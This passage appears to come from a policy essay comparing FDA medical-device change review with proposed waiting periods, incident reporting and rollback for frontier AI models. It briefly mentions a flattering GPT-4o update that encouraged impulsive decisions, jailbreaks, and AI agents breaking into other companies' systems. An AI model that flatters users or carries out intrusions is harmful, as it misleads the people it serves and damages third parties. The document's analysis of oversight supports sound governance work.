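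Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a significantly more capable model can help build future ones. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

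| Arrangement | Time | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full 510(k), MIM's contouring software | 185 days on average | Sale of the new version |
| Special 510(k), same product | 36 days on average | Sale of the new version |
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days | Public release, if the company agrees |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days | Use of a much stronger model to build the next |
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | Use of any new advanced model for that purpose |

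These times are within the range of device reviews, but AI developers release new versions much more often. MIM had a new version cleared about once a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November. If a company released a frontier model every two months and gave the government 30 days to review each one, it would have a model under review about half the time.

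The waiting period also differs from a device review. FDA staff can reject a submission or ask for more data, and the maker cannot sell the new version until they are satisfied. Amodei's waiting period would end on a set date regardless of what anyone had found, unless the agency extended it or the government used its separate power to block the model. It would give evaluators time but set no standard for the model to meet. Like the FDA's rules, it depends on deciding which changes are significant, so a developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too minor to count.

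*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept to throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He would prefer to limit the computing power companies can spend on AI research, partly because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over which models to block.

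### Would review delay fixes?

The usual objection to reviewing every change is that people keep using the faulty version during the review. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a fix had needed even a 30-day review, many of them would have spent a month with a chatbot that encouraged impulsive decisions. Delaying a security fix is worse, because attackers can exploit the fault as soon as they learn of it.

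Plans cleared in advance are meant to solve this problem. Under the trial plan, a developer that found a new jailbreak could retrain the model to refuse it, run the agreed tests and release the fix the same day. The FDA's ordinary rules already make a similar exception for changes that only strengthen cybersecurity.

This reply works for fixes released on their own, but developers often combine fixes with new abilities. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing to help with cyberattacks, but also much better at carrying them out. A regulator could not have cleared the improved refusals quickly without also clearing the improved ability to carry out attacks.

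Developers could keep review from delaying fixes by releasing them separately from new models. They can change filters and system prompts without changing the weights, and can retrain an old model to refuse a new jailbreak while its successor is under review. This would cost more, since they would have to maintain two models. It would also weaken the argument that review delays fixes, because review would mostly delay new abilities.

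### Incident reports and rollback

Some AI developers already face stricter incident-reporting rules than device makers do. The FDA generally gives a device maker 30 days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under Amodei's proposal, developers would disclose serious incidents publicly.

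All of these reporting rules suit a distinct event with an obvious cause. They would probably have missed the GPT-4o update in its first days, when the harm was a slightly worse answer in each of a very large number of conversations. Device reporting can miss drift in a contouring network for the same reason. A developer can see patterns across its users that no single hospital can see, so a change plan could require the developer to report any release it withdraws, even if no one can identify a person it harmed.

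Rollback is easier for a hosted language model than for most devices, because the developer runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI reduced the problem by changing GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night after the release. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. When RaySearch found the fault in its contouring tools, it had to email customers about how to avoid the fault until it had a correction.

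A customer who pins an AI system to one version for stability also keeps that version's faults, but if the developer can override the pin in an emergency, the product is not really locked. A reasonable compromise would let the developer force a change to fix a serious safety fault, provided it tells customers at once and gives them the regression test results.

Some releases cannot be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. If an AI agent has already broken into another company's systems, restoring an older model does not undo the break-in.

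The older version may also be less safe in other ways. Rolling back from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would remove a model that can break into a well-defended network, but it would restore one that refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. A change plan should therefore name the version to restore, and the developer should keep testing that version against new jailbreaks for as long as it may be needed.
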